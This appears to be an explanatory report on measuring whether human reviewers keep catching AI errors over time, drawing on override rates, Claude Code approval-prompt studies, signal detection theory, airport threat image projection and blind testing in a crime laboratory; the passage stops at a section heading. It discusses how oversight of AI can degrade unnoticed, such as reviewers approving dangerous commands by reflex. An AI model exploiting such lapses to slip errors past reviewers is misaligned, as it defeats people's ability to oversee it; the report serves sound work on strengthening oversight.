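# Measuring over time whether human reviewers can still catch AI errors

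## What it means to say that reviewers can catch errors

Human review of AI output means having people read, run or approve what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. AI laboratories use it to check computer code, analyses of experiments and commands that an AI agent is about to execute. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Review protects people only if the reviewers notice when the output is wrong. Finding out whether they are getting better or worse at noticing requires evidence beyond the records most organisations already keep.

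### The trouble with counting rejections

The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, cannot show on its own whether reviewers are able to catch errors. If a laboratory's override rate falls year after year, the AI may be making fewer mistakes, or the reviewers may be missing more of them.

A fall in correct rejections can mean that the AI has improved or that the reviewers have become worse at catching errors. Suppose 10% of outputs contain an error and the reviewer pool (everyone who checks that kind of output for the laboratory) catches 60% of the errors. Correct rejections are then 6% of all outputs. They fall to 1.2% if a better AI makes errors in only 2% of outputs and the reviewers still catch 60% of them. They also fall to 1.2% if the AI doesn't improve and the reviewers catch only 12% of errors. In a batch of 10,000 outputs, the reviewers correctly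 reject 120 in both cases, but they miss 80 errors in the first case and 880 in the second.

Real override rates are even harder to interpret, because reviewers also reject some correct outputs. Suppose they wrongly reject 5% of them throughout. The total override rate then starts at 10.5% and falls to 6.1% if the AI improves, or to 5.7% if the reviewers get worse. Someone watching the rate on a dashboard would struggle to tell which had happened.

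Anthropic has published such figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, which can ask its user to approve each risky command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reported 97%. The two figures do not form a series, and the mix of prompts may have changed between them. Even in a proper series, a fall in rejections from 7% to 3% would be equally consistent with safer commands and with users who had stopped reading. Anthropic took the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledged that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. Users did reject 39% of the agent's plans, though users can reject a plan because they do not want it, even if it contains no errors.

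To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic needed a case with a known answer. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The figure has weaknesses. The testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. It also didn't report how often the same testers blocked harmless commands. Still, unlike the 97% figure, the 13.6% measures how often people caught an error.

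The dangerous command was a planted error, a mistake deliberately added to the work under review to test whether reviewers catch it. A natural error is one that the AI made unprompted, and nobody may know it exists at the time of review. Planting errors removes the ambiguity because the laboratory knows how many there were to find. If it plants 200 and reviewers flag 120, they caught 60%; if they flag 24, they caught 12%. This calculation does not depend on how many mistakes the AI made by itself. How closely the planted errors resemble natural ones remains an open question.

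The Dutch data protection authority gave organisations similar advice in 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, it called counting rejections "a simple method" and a starting point for further investigation, and also recommended deliberately giving assessors misleading outputs.

### Separating ability from suspicion

The catch rate is the share of erroneous items that reviewers flag as wrong. A reviewer can reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting everything, so a test also needs to include correct items and measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct items that reviewers flag as wrong.

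A reviewer can catch nearly every error and still reject most correct work, so catch rate alone can make a poor reviewer look excellent. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers of an AI assistant that recommended restaurants. Some of the recommendations broke one of the customer's criteria. The models caught 99% to 100% of these planted errors, however the assistant described its own checking, and 98% of the catches named the criterion that was actually broken. But as that description grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

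Signal detection theory, a long-established tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two things at work here. Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", is how well a reviewer tells wrong items from correct ones. The criterion, written c, is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before flagging an item. With H for the catch rate (the literature calls a catch a "hit") and F for the false alarm rate, the formulas are:

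d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve. Half of a bell curve lies below its average, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% of it lies below the point one standard deviation above the average, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas for d′ and c come from a model in which every item raises some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, who flags it if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. The amounts form one bell curve for correct items and another of the same width, further to the right, for erroneous items. Measured in standard deviations, the average is 0 for correct items and d′ for erroneous items, and the threshold is k. The false alarm rate F is the share of correct items above the threshold, so z(F) = −k. The catch rate H is the share of erroneous items above it, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H)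 gives d′. Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives c = k − d′/2, which is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two averages. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer cannot tell erroneous items from correct ones. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag items.

If a laboratory's catch rate falls from 80% to 70%, we also need to know how its false alarm rate changed to tell whether its reviewers have become worse at detecting errors.

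| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Second year, false alarms halve | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Second year, false alarms unchanged | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |

If false alarms fall to 10%, the reviewers have become more cautious about flagging but no less able to tell good work from bad, whereas if they stay at 20%, the reviewers have become worse at telling the two apart. The rise from 1.68 to 1.81 in the first case is not evidence of improvement, because it is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.2 with 200 planted errors and 200 correct items in each year.

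Overall accuracy would hide all this. In a test where half the items contain errors, both the first year's reviewers and the more cautious reviewers of the second year judge 80% of items correctly. On a realistic stream in which 2% of items are wrong, the first year's reviewers still score 80%, but the cautious reviewers score nearly 90%, almost entirely because they wrongly flag fewer correct items.

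The formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. If some errors are glaring and others very subtle, reviewers' suspicion will vary more among erroneous items than among correct ones, and a shift in their threshold alone will then change the calculated d′.

A reviewer can have good reason to change criterion. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), which applies the theory to people working with automated aids, treats the best criterion as the one that maximises the expected payoff. This depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and on the error frequency, the share of items that contain an error. Suppose a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a reviewer has a d′ of 1.68. When 10% of items are wrong, the best criterion gives a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%. When the AI improves and only 2% are wrong,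 the best criterion gives about 43% and 3%. The reviewer is as able as before and is behaving sensibly, but now misses more than half of the remaining errors. Missed errors still fall from 2% of all items to about 1.1%.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a compatible result: people who accept more of an AI's advice get better outcomes when the AI is more accurate than they are, but can get worse outcomes when it is less accurate. A laboratory may still object to the lower catch rate. If a single missed error could be catastrophic, nine to one is the wrong trade-off, and reviewers should not have adapted to seeing mostly good work.

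The criterion can also shift without anyone intending it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme linked some of the words in a puzzle, either alone or with one of four kinds of AI help. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But the three groups that received a recommendation from the AI needed less evidence to say a theme was present than the group working alone. In two of those three, the criterion dropped further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but showed no difference in criterion. The experiment measured the criterion for accepting a theme, not for flagging an AI's mistake, and twenty puzzles per person are few for estimating it. Even so, the results suggest that a change of software could shift reviewers'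 criterion, which would complicate comparisons of reviewers before and after the change.

### Errors without an agreed answer

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied this theory to the oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, which in their usage include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. The two things to explain are then sensitivity and response bias (their term for the general tendency to report errors). Features of the task, the system and the person may affect either.

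The scheme is straightforward for inaccuracy, since a scan either shows a haemorrhage or does not. Unfairness is harder, as Langer and colleagues acknowledge, because someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose an AI shortlists 30% of male applicants and 25% of female applicants with similar qualifications. A reviewer who flags this has caught an error if the rule demands equal rates, but has raised a false alarm if the rule tolerates any ratio above four fifths. It is also unclear who gets to choose the rule. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether, if a company sells a hiring system with its own minimum selection rates for minority groups, the customer's overseers would be bound by that interpretation of fairness. Until someone settles which standard applies, nobody can plant an unfair decision and score the reviewer's response. If the standard changes between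 two years, the catch rate will change too, even if the reviewers have not.

### Capacity, demand and the gap between them

A catch rate measures one part of oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. A reviewer who spots every error but has a stop button that does nothing lacks the first of these.

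*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines several terms for research inside AI companies that help clarify what a test measures. Oversight means understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI output for errors. Oversight capacity is the ability to do this, and it consists of understanding and of resources such as staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much oversight happens. Oversight demand is how much the process needs, and the oversight gap is demand minus oversight achieved. A company can have the capacity for oversight and still forgo review, whether to save money or through negligence.

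If reviewers know they are being tested and have an hour for the test, their catch rate is evidence about their capacity to catch errors. Planting errors unannounced in an ordinary working day comes closer to measuring oversight achieved, because the catch rate then includes items that reviewers skimmed or never opened.

The gap can widen even if the catch rate stays the same. If a team reviews 1,000 outputs a week, 10% of which are wrong, and catches 60% of the errors, it misses 40. If it reviews 5,000 outputs a week, only 5% of which are wrong, it misses 100 at the same catch rate. Chan and colleagues describe ways that automation could narrow or widen the gap. It could free researchers to spend more time on review, and AI systems leave logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. But it could also produce results that are harder for people to follow, leave fewer staff to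 check them, and reduce the hands-on knowledge of a codebase that people need to spot errors in it. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how often AI errors currently escape human review.

### What can change between two years

When a catch rate changes from one year to the next, the cause may be the people, the errors or the working conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes error detection as depending on how detectable the errors are and how capable the overseer is, while the organisation provides the time and resources and divides responsibility.

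The pool of reviewers changes when experienced reviewers leave and new ones join, and when those who stay gain or lose skill. Turnover can lower the pool's average skill even if no individual reviewer gets worse.

The errors that reviewers see change as AI systems change. Suppose that half of an AI's errors are easy, with a catch rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a catch rate of 30%. Reviewers catch 60% of all errors. A new model makes far fewer easy errors, so three quarters of its errors are hard. The same reviewers, working exactly as before, now catch 45%. Planting the same errors in both years keeps the mix constant, but those errors may no longer resemble the ones the newest AI makes.

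Working conditions include the time allowed per item, the number of items in a shift, the screen layout and what the organisation rewards. Gaube and colleagues point out that a relevant cue must be available to the overseer, who must then notice it and interpret it correctly. Even a skilled reviewer can miss a cue if the log is hidden or the display is crowded. A heavy workload may also make reviewers miss errors. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Since each tester met only one such command, some of that drop may be due to differences between the testers who met it early and those who met it late. But if most of the drop was due to the number of earlier prompts, a laboratory that doubled the number of approvals per shift could see its catch rate fall with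 the same staff and the same errors.

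## Planted threats in airport X-ray screening

Real bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that an airport cannot judge its staff by how many they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of weapons to the images that staff check during an ordinary shift and records which ones they catch. One European airport collected about 1.2 million results this way in four years, so baggage screening is a good place to see how much can be learned from a long series of planted errors.

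### How the system plants a threat

As a bag passes through the scanner, the software occasionally picks an image of a gun, knife or bomb from a library and inserts it at a random position in the bag's X-ray. The security officer, or screener, sees what looks like a bag with a weapon in it. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the software immediately displays a message that the threat was artificial, and the screener checks the bag again without the added image. A screener who misses the threat also gets a message. If the screener presses the button when the software has planted nothing, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. The system logs each planted threat as caught or missed.

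Airports typically plant threats in 1% to 4% of bags (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). European Union rules prescribe extra training for screeners who fall below a minimum catch rate, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. Screeners know that the system monitors them but not which bags it will plant threats in, so each planted threat is close to a blind test, one that people cannot tell from ordinary work.

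In checked-baggage screening, the system can instead show screeners a complete stored image of a bag that is not there, because they often sit in a separate room and never see the bags themselves. Some of these images contain a bomb and others are harmless. This would not work at a passenger checkpoint, where the screener can see the real bag on the belt.

*One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the principles behind planted threats to a 1964 discussion by the psychologist Donald Broadbent of people who monitor radar screens or inspect industrial products. In the United States, a 1990 law directed the Federal Aviation Administration to improve the human side of airport security. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) set out how the agency would try the method on a new explosives scanner in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila.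 The trial was meant to find out whether the method could improve and maintain screeners' performance as well as monitor it.

Those aims complicate the measurement. Planted threats give screeners practice and feedback. They also make threats less rare, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. The catch rate therefore applies to screeners who see planted threats several times a week, and it might not hold if an airport switched the system off. The feedback may also do some harm. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see artificial threats may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once they learn that the system planted nothing in it.

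### How many planted threats each screener needs

In the largest of these studies, Buser and colleagues analysed cabin baggage screening at one international airport from July 2015 to June 2019. The system planted threats in 2.9% of bags, and 728 screeners responded to 1,199,838 of them.

Luck affects any one screener's score. The software might give one person a gun lying flat in a nearly empty tray and another a bomb seen edge-on behind a laptop. Over enough images the luck evens out, and Buser and colleagues wanted to know how many that takes. They used classical test theory, which treats each observed score X as the sum of a true score T and a random error e:

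X = T + e

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of T plus the variance of e. Reliability is the share that comes from T:

reliability = var(T) / (var(T) + var(e))

A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between screeners and 30% reflects chance. Textbooks recommend at least 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

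Nobody can observe a true score, but two halves of the same test can stand in for two separate tests. Buser and colleagues sorted each screener's results by time, paired neighbouring results and randomly assigned one result from each pair to each half. They calculated every screener's catch rate in both halves and correlated the two rates across screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times with new random draws and averaged the correlations. The correlation is high if screeners who catch more threats in one half also catch more in the other.

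This split-half correlation understates the reliability of the whole test, because each half has only half the images. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for length. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Doubling the number of images to 186 (k = 2) gives 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82. Reaching 0.9 takes a k of about 3.9, or roughly 360 images. Each further gain in reliability therefore requires more images than the last. The formula assumes that all images measure the same ability and that errors are independent. Its predictions closely matched the reliabilities that Buser and colleagues measured directly with up to 100 images, although the changing bags, positions and image libraries at the airport could have violated those assumptions.

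The number of images needed roughly doubled over the four years:

| Target reliability | Images needed, first half-year | Screeners who saw too few | Images needed, eighth half-year | Screeners who saw too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

By the end, only about 18% of screeners had seen enough images for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, the minimum that textbooks recommend for decisions about individuals, and none had seen enough to reach 0.9. This was partly because more screeners were working part of their time elsewhere or on scanners outside the study, so they saw fewer planted images. But scores were also less reliable for screeners who saw as many as before. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the 93 images that gave a reliability of 0.7 in the first half-year would have given only about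 0.53 in the eighth.

### Why scores near the ceiling say less

Reliability fell because the average catch rate rose, which left little room for screeners to differ (a ceiling effect). The average catch rate was below 90% in each of the first five half-years and kept climbing.

As a simplified example, suppose that screeners' true catch rates average 80% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and that each screener sees 100 images. Chance then adds an error with a standard deviation of about 4 points, and reliability is 64 / (64 + 16), or 0.8. Now suppose that the average rises to 92% and the standard deviation of the true rates falls to 3 points. The chance error also falls, to about 2.7 points, but reliability drops to about 0.55. Buser and colleagues found the same pattern over the four years, with measurement error decreasing but real differences between screeners decreasing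 faster.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) found a similar contrast in older data. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* covers 333 cabin baggage screeners over seven months and 74 checked baggage screeners over sixteen. They correlated each screener's catch rate on even days with that screener's catch rate on odd days. For cabin baggage, where catch rates were very high from the start, the correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven. For checked baggage, it was 0.70 with one month and 0.94 with sixteen. The checked baggage images were harder, so scores varied more. Each bomb also appeared in the same bag and position for every screener, so no one got an easier version of the image.

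The checked baggage data also hint at change over time. Hofer and Schwaninger found a correlation of 0.75 between the first eight months and the next eight, well below the 0.94 between even and odd days, although both splits put about eight months of data in each half. Some screeners probably improved or declined relative to their colleagues during the study. For an organisation tracking change, a lower correlation between periods may therefore reflect real changes in performance rather than a fault in the test.

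Reliability in this sense is about telling one screener from another. Measuring how the whole staff is doing takes far fewer images per person. The European airport had about 150,000 results in an average half-year. At a catch rate of 90%, chance in the individual results would give the overall average a standard error of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even allowing for differences between screeners and between images, it's safe to say that the rise in the catch rate was more than noise, but it is difficult to explain.

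### Better screeners or familiar images?

The rise could mean that screeners became better at finding weapons, whether through experience, training or stricter selection of staff. Airports increasingly use training software that gets harder as a screener improves, and Schwaninger and Wales followed screeners through a year of computer-based training. But screeners may also have learned to recognise the airport's stock of images. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations with their data.

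Rough arithmetic suggests that familiarity with the images is a serious possibility. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, which showed each weapon from four angles, so there were only about 500 different weapons at a time. The average screener saw 345 planted images per half-year, or nearly 2,800 over four years. If the libraries had never changed, someone who stayed throughout would have seen each weapon five or six times and received feedback every time. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year, but most stayed in use from one year to the next. The US agency had foreseen this problem in the 1996 plan by Cormier and Fobes, which listed the effect of repeated presentations among the matters for pilot testing.

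Changes in staff could also have contributed, since the newcomers may have been better than the screeners who left. The airport had 403 screeners in the first half-year and 497 in the eighth, but 728 people appear in the data, so many must have joined or left. Comparing only the screeners who stayed for all four years would remove this effect, but not the effect of familiarity.

Buser and colleagues recommend that airports monitor the average detection rate and replace the easiest images when it approaches 90%. The replacements make differences between screeners measurable again, but they also make the test harder, so the average may fall even if the screeners are as good as before. An airport that follows this advice needs another way to compare results across years, such as a secret set of images that stays the same.

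New equipment can make earlier and later catch rates impossible to compare, because it changes the screeners' task. Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues, in *Time on Task Effects During Interactive Visual Search*, describe a worldwide move from flat X-ray images to three-dimensional scans that screeners can rotate and enlarge. Buser and colleagues had to leave out data from several new systems that the airport tried during their study.

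### The missing false alarms

The catch rate may also have risen simply because screeners became more willing to press the button. To rule this out, an airport would also need the false alarm rate. Buser and colleagues had only a total count of rejected bags without planted threats, which included many bags correctly rejected for things like oversized bottles of liquid or electronics that passengers should have taken out.

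The omission could matter a lot because screeners differ widely in how often they flag bags. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study of cabin baggage screeners, the estimated rate of alarms on bags without a planted threat ranged from 0% to 19%. Part of that range may reflect real prohibited items, which the system did not distinguish from mistakes. But a screener who flags a fifth of all bags will look better in the log than an equally skilled colleague who flags very few. The whole-bag images used for checked baggage avoid this problem. Hofer and Schwaninger's system showed the same bags with and without bombs, so it could identify false alarms.

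Even with false alarm rates, d′ can mislead in this task, because it assumes that harmless and dangerous bags vary equally in how suspicious they look. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an experiment in which professional screeners had a higher d′ when threats were rarer, although they also worked faster. They are unlikely to have become both faster and more perceptive because there was less to find. The better explanation is that dangerous bags vary more than harmless ones in how suspicious they look, since some hold an obvious gun and others a bomb that resembles a radio.

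An alternative measure, dₐ, allows for this:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

H is the catch rate, F is the false alarm rate, and s is the width of the bell curve for harmless bags divided by the width of the curve for dangerous ones. Buser's experiment gave an s of about 0.65, close to the 0.6 of earlier studies. If s is 0.6, a screener who catches 80% of threats and wrongly flags 20% of harmless bags might drop to 64% and 5% after becoming more reluctant to flag anything. The screener's ability has not changed, and dₐ stays at 1.63, but d′ rises from 1.68 to 2.00. An organisation that relied on d′ would wrongly report an improvement. The risk is greatest when the share of bad items changes between years, because people then tend to change how readily they flag.

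### Long sessions and busy periods

European rules limit a screener to 20 minutes of X-ray images before a break or a change of task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested whether longer sessions would make screeners miss more threats. For four months, 22 screeners at an international airport could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to the usual rotation. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from passengers. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, then dropped those who completed fewer than eight sessions.

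The two groups caught almost the same share of planted threats, 85.5% with longer sessions and 85.7% with the usual ones. But the study could have missed a true difference of 4 percentage points, because the groups were small and individual catch rates had a standard deviation of 7 points. It was also a weak test of longer sessions, because screeners could stop whenever they felt tired and the average session in the longer group lasted only 35 minutes.

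Within the longer sessions, the catch rate held steady when the flow of bags was slow or average, but fell over time when screeners processed many images per minute. Screeners also worked faster as the session went on and sent fewer bags for a manual search. They may have been saving effort by flagging fewer bags, but without proper false alarm rates the researchers could not rule out a loss of sensitivity.

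A much larger study found that these effects can be small. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 planted images that 1,482 screeners saw over two years at an airport where staff worked both in the checkpoint lanes and in a remote room. Catch rates fell slightly during a session, and fell faster when the flow of bags was high. Screeners did better in the remote room. Under the fitted model, someone who caught 90% of planted threats in the lanes would catch about 91% in the remote room. The airport did not assign shifts at random, so some of that difference may have other causes.

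In both studies, differences between screeners mattered much more than working conditions. In the four-month study, who the screener was accounted for 9.9% of the variance in catches, against 1.8% for time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. When an airport compares two years, a change in staff could therefore easily outweigh a change in how long screeners work. However, the sessions were within a fairly normal range, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if an employer doubled the workload.

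### Do planted threats predict real ones?

A high score means little if screeners get it by noticing that planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted images from an airport, and the screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some had visual artefacts, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. Others showed a scene that made no sense, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where any attacker would expect staff to see it. The screeners judged only 8% of images unrealistic when the software had placed the weapon in a bag or suitcase, but 65% when the weapon was among loose items in a tray.

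The artefacts helped screeners only a little. In a follow-up study, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 83 other screeners search the same images, mixed with harmless ones. Weapons that appeared to pass through other objects were no easier to find. Screeners detected weapons at odd angles about 6.5 percentage points more often, but only about one image in six had this flaw. Without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

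Easy hiding places had a larger effect on the catch rate, which was about 10 points lower when Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of uncluttered bags and trays. Someone smuggling a real bomb would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the ordinary score overstates how often screeners would catch a determined attacker. Other tests could overstate catch rates in the same way if testers plant errors where it is convenient rather than where errors naturally occur.

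The most direct check is to send real objects through the checkpoint. The airport in the four-year study regularly recruited people to carry guns, knives, imitation bombs and other banned items through its checkpoints. Buser and colleagues compared the results of about 1,200 of these covert tests (their paper gives both 1,184 and 1,194) with the screeners' planted-image scores from within six months of each test. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images.

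Screeners who scored better on planted images also caught more real items. When a screener's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of catching an item were nearly 1.5 times as high (1.48 in the paper's text and 1.46 in its table). That would raise a 79% catch rate to about 85%. The estimate controls for the kind of item, the checkpoint, the machine and how hard the item was to find. Earlier evidence was mixed. Buser and colleagues cite a study that found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one dataset and none in another.

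This is good evidence that planted images can help to identify stronger and weaker screeners. Buser and colleagues also conclude that airports can use the scores to compare performance over time, but the evidence for that is weaker. If all screeners gradually learned to recognise the stored images, their scores would rise even if they got no better at finding real weapons. The best screeners would still score highest, and the scores would still predict who does best in covert tests. To rule out this explanation for rising scores, an airport would have to show that catch rates in covert tests rose too, and Buser and colleagues did not report covert results year by year.

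A weakness of covert tests is that the result depends heavily on how well the tester hides the item. The airport graded its tests for difficulty. In the reference case of the statistical model, a screener with an average score would catch about 82% of items in the easiest tests and about 35% in the hardest. The quality control team reviewed the grades after each test, when it already knew the outcome, which may have exaggerated the gap. Still, a modest change in the mix of easy and hard tests could change an airport's catch rate more than years of training would.

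The best-known covert tests, those of the US Transportation Security Administration, show why catch rates from different rounds can be hard to compare. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got banned items past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In 2017 it reported a failure rate of around 80% in a later round. By these figures, the share of items caught rose from about 4% to about 20%. But the inspector general for the Department of Homeland Security classified the detailed results of the later round, so outsiders cannot check whether the two rounds used similar items and hid them equally well. If the items in the later round were easier to find, staff could have caught more of them without having become any better at screening.

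## Repeated blind tests in laboratories, clinics, exam marking and email security

Airport software can automatically add an image of a weapon to a bag's X-ray. In most other kinds of work, someone has to prepare each test item, and organisations trade off realism, secrecy and cost in different ways.

| Programme | Test item | Do staff know it is a test? | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston crime laboratory | A mock case in the normal queue | Not unless they recognise it | Whether the reported result fits the known answer |
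| UK breast screening | A set of 60 mammograms | Yes | Cancers found and healthy cases wrongly recalled |
| School exams in England | A pupil's answer that a senior examiner has already marked | No | Distance from the senior examiner's mark |
| Phishing exercises | A fake email | No | Whether the employee clicks |

### Mock cases in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center analyses evidence mainly for the city's police. Since 2015 its quality division, which is separate from the laboratory sections, has mixed mock cases in with real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the division prepares them. For a drink-driving case, staff buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the vendor's label and pack the tubes in a standard police kit. They invent the driver's name and licence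 number and choose a Houston address from an online map. For a burglary, a member of staff might register their fingerprints in the local database under an alias and then handle a crowbar. The evidence enters the system under the name of a real police officer, and the division warns the officer in case an analyst calls.

By the end of 2018 the laboratory had submitted 973 mock cases and completed 901, all satisfactorily. The results that surprised the quality division came from its own mistakes in preparing the cases. For example, one analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample meant to be pure cocaine because the division had contaminated it.

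A perfect record can't show improvement and may hide a decline. If each case has the same chance p of producing an error, the chance of n cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 901 cases, this falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.33%, so the laboratory's error rate on such cases was probably lower than that. The bound is much looser when there are fewer cases. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 mock firearms cases over five and a half years, again without an error. Even if 2% of such cases produced an error, the firearms section would have had a 36% chance of recording none.

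The firearms results also depend on what counts as an error. Examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them, and they can answer "identification", "elimination" or "inconclusive". They made no false identifications or eliminations, but they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of 558 comparisons, including 74% of those between items from different guns and 31% of those between items from the same gun. The laboratory accepts these answers as satisfactory, since a bullet can be too damaged to compare, and it deliberately submits difficult evidence. If examiners became less able to read the marks but more cautious, their error rate could stay at zero while the share of inconclusive answers rose.

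About nine firearms cases a year, spread over 11 examiners, are too few to show such a change. Charts in the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) show that in 2025 the quality division submitted 12 mock cases to the firearms section, which finished analysing one. Blind testing in toxicology is better able to show a change. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* covers 317 mock samples in under three years, 89 of them without alcohol and the rest at five set concentrations. A laboratory that repeats the same concentrations every year keeps the difficulty of its tests constant, and the alcohol-free samples would reveal false alarms.

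Making the test cases takes more labour than money. The laboratory spent nearly $29,000 on supplies for toxicology cases in 2018 and nothing on supplies for firearms cases, but Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. The 2018 target was 5% of casework, or 71 cases a month across all sections. The monthly goals for 2025 total 29 cases. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* notes that Houston ran its programme without a substantial budget increase, but that a smaller laboratory without a quality division would find it hard to copy.

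### How analysts recognise a test

Analysts recognised 51 of the 901 completed blind cases as tests, including about 11% of those in the drugs section and 3% in toxicology. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so staff in the quality division began writing with their non-dominant hand. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples gave almost identical readings. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold one. One firearms examiner correctly suspected a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun.

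The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for correctly identifying a test and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. It wants them to report their suspicions because a test that an analyst recognised but didn't report would count as ordinary work. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. The 51 recognised cases also include only correct guesses, although some analysts guessed wrong and paid the fine, according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026). Without a count of the wrong guesses, it is hard to say how well analysts can tell mock cases from real ones.

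Recognising a test matters if it changes what people do. Undark reports on a 2025 analysis of the Houston firearms data by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, who found that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had recognised a test. The laboratory never scores that answer as an error, so choosing it would be a sensible way for examiners to protect themselves. However, only three of the 11 examiners recognised any tests, and the evidence they recognised as a test may have differed in other ways from the evidence they did not. Max Guyll, a psychologist who studies firearms examination, told Undark that several problems prevent firm conclusions, and the journal has opened an investigation into concerns about the paper. Peter Stout, who heads the laboratory and worked with Scurich on the analysis, cautions that so few examiners may not represent the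 roughly 900 in the country.

Other work gives stronger evidence that people behave differently when they know someone is watching. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, hospital staff followed hand-washing rules 24 percentage points more often under open observation than under covert observation. The gap varied with occupation and location, so a hospital could not correct its open figures by subtracting a constant. Laboratories also make a special effort on tests they know about. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although they would analyse a real sample only once. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 comparison in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on blind samples than on declared ones.

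A decline in scores on declared tests is therefore hard to attribute to haste. But such tests would not detect whether reviewers who kept their skill had stopped bothering to check for errors in everyday work.

### A sudden rise in errors on a declared test

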